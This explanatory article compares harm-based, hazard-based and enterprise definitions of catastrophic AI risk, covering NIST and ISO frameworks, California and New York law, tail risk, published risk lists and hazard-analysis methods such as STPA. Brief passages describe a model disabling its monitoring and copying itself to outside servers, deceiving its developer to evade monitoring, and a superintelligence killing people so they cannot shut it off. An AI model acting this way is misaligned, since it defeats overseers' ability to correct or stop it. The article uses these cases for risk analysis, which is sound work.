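# Catastrophic and low-probability AI risks under harm-based, hazard-based and enterprise framings of risk

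## Three definitions of AI risk, and what counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will contribute to very large losses, such as mass deaths or lasting damage to a society. Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that develop them. These companies assess the risk with methods largely from older fields, such as product safety and corporate risk management, and those fields define risk differently.

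The choice of definition hardly matters for ordinary failures. If a chatbot leaks customers' addresses, people are harmed, an engineer can find the flaw behind the leak, and the company loses money and reputation, so any sensible definition of risk will include it. Rare and enormous losses are harder to place because they may fall almost entirely on people outside the company and have usually never happened before. Whether such a loss counts as a risk, and how high it ranks, depends a good deal on the definition.

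Three definitions of AI risk are common. A harm-based framing starts from who or what could suffer. A hazard-based framing, which safety engineers usually use, starts from the sources of harm and how they could lead to an accident. An enterprise framing starts from an organisation's objectives and treats anything uncertain that could affect them as a risk.

### Harm, hazards and objectives

The best-known harm-based text for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It treats the negative side of risk as a function of a harm's magnitude and likelihood, and lists who or what can be harmed: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

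The framework's Figure 1 sorts examples of harm under three headings, which the summary *Framing AI risks* paraphrases. Harm to people includes discrimination against a group, harm to society, and harm to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety. Harm to an organisation includes harm to its operations or reputation, security breaches and monetary loss. Harm to an ecosystem includes harm to the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. The figure is useful for thinking about who might suffer, but it doesn't show how large a harm is. A lending model that turns away one qualified applicant and a pandemic that starts with a model's advice would both go under harm to people.

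ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is the standard source for the hazard-based framing. The international standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for committees that draft safety standards for products and systems. The guide defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It divides that probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

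These terms apply roughly as follows to a frontier model that can give working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The model is the hazard. A hostile user with access to it creates a hazardous situation, the release of the pathogen is the hazardous event, and the deaths are the harm. Engineers can intervene at every stage. Under the guide's ranking of interventions, designers should remove the hazard from the design if they can, add guards if they cannot, and rely on information for users last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

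The guide defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. This definition does not obviously cover serious damage to a society, such as citizens no longer being able to tell whether an election was honest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide as protecting people, society and infrastructure, which is broader than the guide's own wording. The guide does mention society when it bases the tolerable level of risk on "the current values of society" rather than on a manufacturer's preferences.

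The enterprise framing usually comes from ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations of every kind. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, good or bad, so risk covers an unexpectedly successful product as well as a lawsuit. A consequence is the outcome of an event "affecting objectives". Read literally, this definition excludes any outcome that affects none of the organisation's objectives, even if it harms many people outside the organisation.

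Few risk managers would take the literal reading that far, and the standard does not require them to. A company can make public safety one of its objectives. Even one that does not will usually want to avoid the prosecution, ruinous lawsuits and loss of its best staff that a mass-casualty event could bring. So the enterprise framing can cover a catastrophe, but only to the extent that the organisation cares about it or suffers from it. A third edition of the standard, ISO's *Risk management*, is now a committee draft and will replace the 2018 text.

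Insurance shows the practical difference. Suppose a developer buys insurance against lawsuits over a biological attack in which its model played a part. In the enterprise framing, the company has reduced its exposure by transferring some of it to the insurer, but the people who might die in the attack are no safer. Largely for this reason, Ziosi and colleagues, who organize their review of the field by the steps of ISO 31000, take most of its content from Guide 51 instead and do not count risk transfer as mitigation.

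### How the AI RMF mixes the three

The AI RMF uses more than one framing of risk. Its opening chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), adapts from ISO 31000 the idea that impacts may be positive or negative, and takes ISO's definition of risk management word for word. Its formula for negative impact, based on the magnitude and likelihood of harm, comes from Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on managing federal information. The chapter also recommends that organisations include AI risk in their enterprise risk management, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, partly for efficiency.

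NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical half of the framework, sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets the policies, responsibilities, culture and risk tolerance within which everyone else works.
- **Map:** it establishes what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large those effects are.
- **Measure:** it tests and tracks the risks from Map, starting with the most significant, and documents those that it cannot measure.
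- **Manage:** it decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, ranks the risks, and mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each of them.

NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, though most users would set up Govern and then start with Map. All three framings appear in the functions. Map includes assessing the likelihood and magnitude of impacts on society and the business value of the system. Measure includes some safety engineering, since the developer must show that a system "can fail safely". Manage lists risk transfer, which insurance provides, as one of four responses.

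The mixture is workable for a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool. But a frontier developer's systems could harm society and the planet, while the developer sets its own risk tolerance within the law, so the people who could be harmed are not the people who decide how much risk to accept. Under NIST's framework, which the agency is now revising, development and deployment should stop where "catastrophic risks are present". NIST does not define "catastrophic" there, but legislators have supplied definitions.

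### What the law counts as catastrophic

California legislated first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

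The enacted text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), builds its definition from several conditions, and all of them must hold. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment, must materially contribute to a loss above a set size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The loss must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

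- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York now has the same definition, but older summaries of its law may give the previous one. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", with a threshold that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the whole article, and the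 new text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's definition almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by the same day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law.

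The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no numerical threshold for catastrophe. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. It names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess.

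| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Size of loss | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property | Same as California | No figure |
| Single incident | Required | Required | Not required |
| Dangers on the list | Mass-casualty weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evasion of control | Same as California | Mass-casualty weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
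| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, in support of binding duties |

The American definition combines the harm-based and hazard-based framings. It sets thresholds for casualties and monetary damage, but counts only harm that comes about in certain ways. The enterprise framing is almost absent. New York even specifies that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a collapse in the developer's share price, though a serious enterprise risk, cannot by itself count as a catastrophe.

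The definition sets a low threshold, since a bad railway accident can cause 51 serious injuries. It has no higher tiers, so an attack that injures 51 people falls into the same category as one that kills five million. It also does not specify how improbable a risk can be and still count as "material", so a developer that puts the chance of a pandemic at one in a million could argue either that the risk is material or that it is not. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

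The state laws may not last in their present form. Illinois has joined California and New York in having a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill in the US Senate in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

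### Three kinds of catastrophe

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. For example, a developer might run thousands of copies of its newest model as programmers inside its own network. The model might learn to switch off parts of the monitoring, copy itself to outside servers and pursue a goal that nobody there intended. This state is dangerous even though nobody has been hurt yet. A hazard-based framing suits this case well because engineers can look for the dangerous state before anyone gets hurt, while a list of possible victims gives them little to start from. California's law partly addresses this problem. It still defines a catastrophe by the 50 casualties or the billion dollars in damage, but it also requires developers to report certain earlier events, including a model deceiving its developer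 to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In mass-casualty misuse, a person or group uses a model to kill many people. The usual example is a biological weapon, where the model supplies expertise that a small group of attackers lacks. The model need not malfunction, and may do exactly what its user asks. Guide 51 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but by this it means readily predictable human behaviour, and its examples of users include children and elderly people. A child putting a toy in her mouth fits this concept easily, but a developer has to stretch it to cover an attacker who hides his purpose and splits his questions across many accounts.

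Societal-scale harm without a single accident is the hardest case to classify. Suppose that over ten years courts, newsrooms and ministries come to rely on a handful of models that share blind spots, and that the people who could once have checked the models' work retire without successors. Public decisions get worse, and nobody is in a position to correct them. No single incident or developer caused the harm. The California and New York definitions exclude this case because they require a single incident. The EU code covers part of it under harmful manipulation, and the AI RMF is clearly broad enough to include it, since NIST counts society among those who can suffer harm and accepts that risks may be "systemic or localized".

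Ziosi and colleagues describe one way this kind of harm could build up unnoticed. Frontier developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, which is sometimes a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Each release becomes part of the next baseline, so the absolute level of risk can climb across the industry even if every assessment finds that the new model adds only a little.

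### Expected loss and the tail

NIST and Guide 51 both combine probability with severity, and neither lays down how. The commonest way is to multiply. The expected loss is the probability of each possible event times the loss if it happens, added up over all the events:

Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the probability of an event within some period, usually a year, and L is the loss it would cause. Tail risk is the part of the total that comes from improbable outcomes far worse than the usual ones. An invented example, with losses in dollars to everyone affected, shows how large that part can be.

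| Event in one year | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 1 in 2 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Serious data breach | 1 in 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
| **Total** | | | **$120 million** |

The catastrophe accounts for five-sixths of the expected loss. Yet a company that kept perfect records for ten years would have a 99.9 per cent chance of not seeing one in that time, and its records would then show an average loss of about $20 million a year. That average leaves out the largest component of the expected loss because the catastrophe has not occurred yet.

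A model's average also obscures the catastrophe. The $120 million figure includes it, but no single year could produce that loss, and it looks like a sum a large company could pay. The total would be the same if a steady annual bill of $100 million for customer refunds replaced the catastrophe. Describing the tail requires a separate figure, such as the probability that losses will exceed a given size. The American statutes specify a size but no probability.

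The total is also only as reliable as its least certain estimate. The first two probabilities could come from records, but the third is a judgement, and careful people might differ over it by a factor of ten in either direction. If the third probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $1.02 billion, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the loss falls to $30 million. More precise estimates for data breaches would not narrow that range.

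The choice of framing also changes the expected loss. The catastrophe would cost the world a trillion dollars, but a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than its full value. With the loss capped at that amount, the catastrophe adds $5 million to the company's expected loss and becomes the smallest of the three rows.

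## Listing the people and things that could be harmed

In a harm-based assessment, the assessor first lists the groups that an AI system could hurt, then identifies the kinds of harm each could suffer, consults people outside the team, and records the result. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) explains how to do this for catastrophic risks, as a supplement to the AI RMF.

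Barrett and colleagues propose a list that starts with a developer's own operations and assets, then moves outwards to other organisations, individuals, especially vulnerable groups, and society. For a model that can plan experiments in biology, the list would include the laboratories that use it, their staff, the people who live nearby and, if a dangerous pathogen got out, everyone who could catch it. Most of those people will never have used the model. NIST likewise warns that the communities an AI system harms are not always its direct users.

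The assessor then asks what harm each group could suffer. A wrong protocol could injure a laboratory worker, and an outbreak could overwhelm a region's hospitals. For society, Barrett and colleagues list damage to critical infrastructure, economic and national security, democratic institutions, quality of life, and the environment. They also turn articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, such as how a system's decisions could affect the right to life. They tell assessors to keep a scenario on the list even if it seems unlikely or nobody can yet measure it. Without that instruction, an assessor relying on past experience would probably leave the pandemic out.

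Consultation is harder for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. The AI RMF recommends that developers use feedback from people outside the team that built the system, and Barrett and colleagues add hotlines for reporting misuse and a way for people whose rights the system has violated to seek a remedy. These measures work for a lending model because rejected applicants can describe what happened to them. A pandemic could affect anyone, and few members of the public know how a model might help to start one. In practice the developer would have to ask epidemiologists, health agencies and security services, who know a lot about the harm but can't accept the risk on the public's behalf.

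The written record should at least name the group at risk, the harm, the evidence, the largest plausible scale and what remains unknown. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer review it at planned milestones or once a year, whichever comes first, and decide beforehand which events, such as the arrival of much more powerful systems, should trigger an earlier review. They also recommend that the developer tell outsiders about the main risk factors by the time of deployment, without details that would help an attacker. According to Ziosi and colleagues, however, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

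### Two published lists

Most assessors start from an existing list, often NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called AI 600-1. It adapts the AI RMF to models that generate text, images and other content, and defines twelve risks. The last column of the table below marks a risk as mass-casualty or society-wide only if NIST's definition refers to mass-casualty weapons or to damage on the scale of a society or its environment.

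| Risk in AI 600-1 | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass-casualty |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output that misleads users | – |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | – |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | – |
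| Environmental impacts | Harm to ecosystems from the computing that models need | Society-wide |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups, and outputs that are too alike | – |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or undue aversion to it | – |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns | Society-wide |
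| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | – |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | – |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Imagery such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of adults | – |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted components and data from other suppliers | – |

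That makes three entries out of twelve. A looser count would add information security, because a cyberattack could shut down a power grid, and homogenization, because many institutions that rely on the same model could fail together. None of the twelve entries covers loss of control.

NIST deliberately restricted the document to risks for which evidence existed in July 2024, excluding "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Even the entry on weapons cites research, on models now more than two years old, that found language models gave attackers little help beyond what a search engine could. Requiring evidence makes sense for privacy leaks, which happen often enough to leave a record, but it keeps a catastrophic risk off the list until something has gone wrong or a test has come close to showing that it could.

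*The AI risk repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. It sorts them by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The subject categories consist of seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

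Nine of the 24 subdomains concern catastrophe in some form, judging by the definitions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Two mention mass harm directly, one on weapons and cyberattacks and one on AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Another, on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, is close to loss of control. The other six are society-wide: the loss of a shared reality, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, the centralisation of power, rising inequality, the devaluation of human work, and environmental harm. The count excludes competition between developers and failures of governance because these two subdomains are conditions that make other harms more likely.

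### Whether long lists divert attention

The main criticism of lists like these is that they spread attention thinly. A team of twelve that assigned one person to each risk in AI 600-1 would have as many people working on mass-casualty weapons as on intellectual property. NIST doesn't recommend this, and suggests that organisations may allocate resources by severity and likelihood. But neither the list nor the AI RMF's figure of harms shows how large each risk or harm is.

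The length of a list is also poor evidence of how anyone spends their time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks, and its compilers similarly caution that it reflects what the literature proposes, not which measures organisations use or how well they work.

A better test is to give experts a long list and see what they pick out. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this with MIT's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that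 might occur in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practice continues, and again assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under current practice, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5 per cent, with weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 and power centralisation at 18.0. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three are diffuse harms, a kind of harm that is said to distract from catastrophic risks.

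The definition of "catastrophic" partly explains this. Saeri and colleagues included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. A slow loss spread over an entire economy could therefore qualify without killing anyone, and experts may have had money in mind for one risk and deaths for another. The panel also consisted of people who work on AI risk, some of whom nominated themselves, and they may well be more worried than others. The percentages are probably too high as forecasts and more useful as a rough guide to what specialists worry about.

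The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have had 12.5 per cent. Concern was widely spread, but experts still chose the risk with the clearest route to mass deaths about twice as often as they would have by chance. This is mild evidence against the charge, because specialists given a long list still picked out the catastrophic entries, although they did not agree on a few priorities.

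MIT's initiative also runs an incident tracker. Incident records are a good check on the ordinary harms on a list because they show which harms have already happened and to whom, but they contain nothing about catastrophes that have not happened yet. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers report the severity and type of harm for every incident in a standard format.

### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

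Critics of existential-risk research make the opposite charge, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already causing. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits.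 A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many tests (p = 0.051). The third study found a nonsignificant rise of 0.11 points, so the earlier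 drop may well have been chance.

In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. A developer that consulted the public and followed its ratings would therefore probably prioritize immediate harms.

These results are good evidence about how the public responds to a few headlines, but weak evidence about companies. A survey respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias. A company has limited engineers and computing power, so time spent testing whether a model helps with bioweapons is unavailable for other work. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the experiments as counting against a simple account of distraction in individuals, while leaving open how institutions set agendas and divide funding and expertise. Hoes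 and Gilardi's regressions also test only whether catastrophe displaces present harms, not whether a long list of present harms displaces catastrophe.

Opinion data can show which risks a company's staff or customers consider important, but not how the company divides its effort. All of its employees could name bioweapons as their chief worry even if only two people worked on that risk. An outsider would need the company's records of the staff and computing time spent on each risk, the tests it ran before each release, and the findings that led it to delay or change a release.

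### People outside the firm

The strongest reason to list victims first is that most of them do not work for the developer. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. The panel rated users and other affected members of the public 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. Developers usually scored 3 or 4, which the researchers attributed to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation rather than direct harm. The panel also rated how responsible each group was for addressing the risks. It gave developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and affected members of the public only 2 or 3.

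A harm-based risk register would therefore have one entry for the people killed in a biological attack and another for the developer's legal costs. Recording the deaths separately doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the entry, but it lets a later reader ask what the company did about them.

### Disasters that build up without an accident

The other advantage of a harm-based assessment is that it can include losses that no single accident caused. An assessor can ask what could happen to courts or hospitals over ten years without first identifying an explosion, a leak or an attack. Barrett and colleagues describe five routes to harm on this scale, which they take from 2022 work by Mallah and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. The examples below are invented.

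| Route | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time | Minor errors in AI-written patient summaries pass into later summaries until a hospital can't trust its records |
| Accrued | A severe event that is improbable in the short term becomes fairly probable over a longer period | A model that controls a dam has a small chance each year of opening the gates at the wrong time |
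| Correlated | Many copies or users of a system make the same mistake | Every large employer in a city screens applicants with the same model |
| Latent | The harm appears only after release, when uses, conditions or capabilities change | Customers connect a chatbot to software that can order laboratory supplies |
| Compounding | The harm needs another problem or an unusual condition to occur as well | A model that balances a power grid fails dangerously only when a storm has cut off its human operators |

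Assessors tend to miss accrued risk because one-year estimates don't show it. If the dam has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in thirty years is about 26 per cent. Assessors who look only one year ahead will correctly report 1 per cent every time. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that assessors ask whether their answers would change over a longer period.

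Correlated harm is also easy to miss because testing systems one at a time doesn't reveal it. Suppose ten employers in a city use screening tools that each wrongly reject 5 per cent of good applicants. If the tools make their errors independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten use the same model and it treats the same application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 20, and thousands of people may be unable to find work anywhere in the city. A test at any one employer would show a 5 per cent error rate in both cases. NIST calls the shared use of one model an "algorithmic monoculture" and mentions that it could occur in employment and lending.

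*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) extends this reasoning to the largest possible losses, existential catastrophes, which kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, such a catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people so that they cannot switch it off, and then use their bodies as raw material.

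On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken a society over many years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has changed how citizens behave. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but the economy, politics and the military depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others and return in a worse form.

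If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the dispute over distraction is partly mistaken, because work on present harms is also work on existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a related argument, that the harms of existing systems can worsen existential risks from other sources. The paper presents its analysis as only a first step and calls for estimates of how likely its mechanisms are. Kasirzadeh's thought experiment shows that a slow collapse is conceivable but gives no probability for one. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that every present harm matters equally for the long run. Copyright infringement, for example, could be costly and unjust without doing much to weaken a society's ability to withstand a shock.

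The accumulative hypothesis also assumes that a society has critical thresholds beyond which a modest shock can cause collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set them. An assessor can record that trust in elections has fallen, or that more power companies now rely on the same model, but without a threshold nobody can say how much further these trends could go before a modest shock could cause collapse.

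## Finding the hazards and the paths to disaster

Hazard analysis starts with the sources of harm and follows the paths from each one to an accident, so that engineers can block those paths. Engineers cannot work out what to change from a list of possible victims alone. For example, a developer can record that a pandemic would kill millions of people without learning which part of its own work could contribute to one.

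Aerospace engineers created this approach, which they called system safety, in the 1950s for American intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, an MIT News interview with a leading safety engineer. Leveson criticises "fly-fix-fly", the habit of improving a system after each accident. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her work, she objects because improving safety afterwards is not good enough when an accident could involve nuclear weapons or a reactor. It is not good enough for catastrophic AI risk either, which also has no past cases to learn from.

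A complete analysis would list every dangerous event and every combination of causes that could produce it, which nobody can do for a large system. Each method therefore has analysts list something more manageable, and relies on an assumption about how accidents happen to justify leaving out the rest.

### Methods that start from failures

In a fault tree, analysts put an unwanted event at the top and work down through its causes, joining them with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. If the event is the theft of a model's weights, the files that hold what it learned in training, one branch might require both that a thief reaches the files and that the network doesn't block their transfer out. An event tree starts with one event and works forward to its possible outcomes. A bow-tie diagram puts the event in the middle, with causes and preventive measures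 on the left and consequences and emergency measures on the right.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step of a process. For a chemical pipe, that means considering no flow, too much flow and too little.

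| Method | What analysts list | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Causes that could combine to produce an unwanted event | The event is identifiable, and its causes either happen or don't, in straight chains |
| FMEA | Ways each component could fail, and the effects | Harm begins with a component that fails |
| HAZOP | Departures from the intended behaviour of a process | Someone has defined the intended behaviour, and nobody is trying to defeat the system |

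These assumptions work fairly well for pumps and valves, but they can mislead even in aviation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. Anyone who had treated the battery and the smoke system as independent would have overestimated the protection the smoke system gave.

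Some accidents involve no failed component, so an analyst looking for broken parts would miss them. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to cut its descent engines as soon as it touched down, and its software relied on sensors in the legs to detect the landing. The sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but it wasn't in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

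Frontier models fit the assumptions even less well. Nobody has written down what a general-purpose model should do in every situation, so a HAZOP team has no full design intent to compare its behavior with. A model that helps a terrorist may be working exactly as designed. People could also lose control of AI systems gradually, with no single event to put at the top of a fault tree.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) found more than 100 risk assessment techniques in standards and other industries and selected ten for developers of advanced AI. They required techniques that could handle harm to society, not only to a business, and excluded those that neglect tail risks. They also left out many hardware reliability techniques, because hardware failures seemed much less important to an AI catastrophe. Other researchers had already used fault and event trees to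 analyse a takeover by a superintelligent system. Koessler and Schuett thought these trees might be too simple on their own, because they reduce a risk to yes-or-no events in linear chains.

Chains of events are more useful for analysing some kinds of misuse. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, point out that security researchers have long catalogued the stages of a cyberattack, so analysts can follow an attack step by step and even try to estimate the probability of each step. Analysts have no comparable catalogue for loss of control.

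### Safety as a problem of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on a different view of accidents. In this view, safety means keeping a system within certain limits, and accidents happen when the people or machines that should enforce those limits do not. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps, and the Mars lander can illustrate all of them.

Analysts first agree on the losses to prevent, which can involve anything a stakeholder values. They then identify the hazards, which in STPA are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. For the lander, the loss to prevent is loss of the mission, and one hazard is that the craft approaches the ground too fast to land safely. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the craft must slow to a safe landing speed before it reaches the ground. Leveson and Thomas recommend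 no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component or a cause.

This definition is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, under which a highly capable model would itself be a hazard. In STPA, the term covers only states that designers never want. Leveson and Thomas do not count flight as a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. For the same reason, a model's ability in biology would not be a hazard, but an untrusted user's access to dangerous help with biology would be.

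The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). Each controller acts on its own picture of the system, which may be wrong. The lander's software, for example, acted as if the craft had already landed. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a manager who has the authority to stop a machine but receives no information about when to stop it.

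Analysts next take every command in the diagram and ask how it could create a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- the controller does not give the command when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or continues too long.

The lander's software gave the shutdown command too early. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but the claim applies only to the types of unsafe command. Analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and they can miss some.

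In the last step, they work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not work. A controller may decide badly despite having correct information, or its information may be false or late, as with the lander. A safe command may fail to arrive, or may arrive and have no effect.

STPA suits tail risk because analysts assume the worst conditions throughout. They keep a hazard even if it seems improbable or a safeguard already exists. However, STPA can produce a very long list with no indication of which entries are likely.

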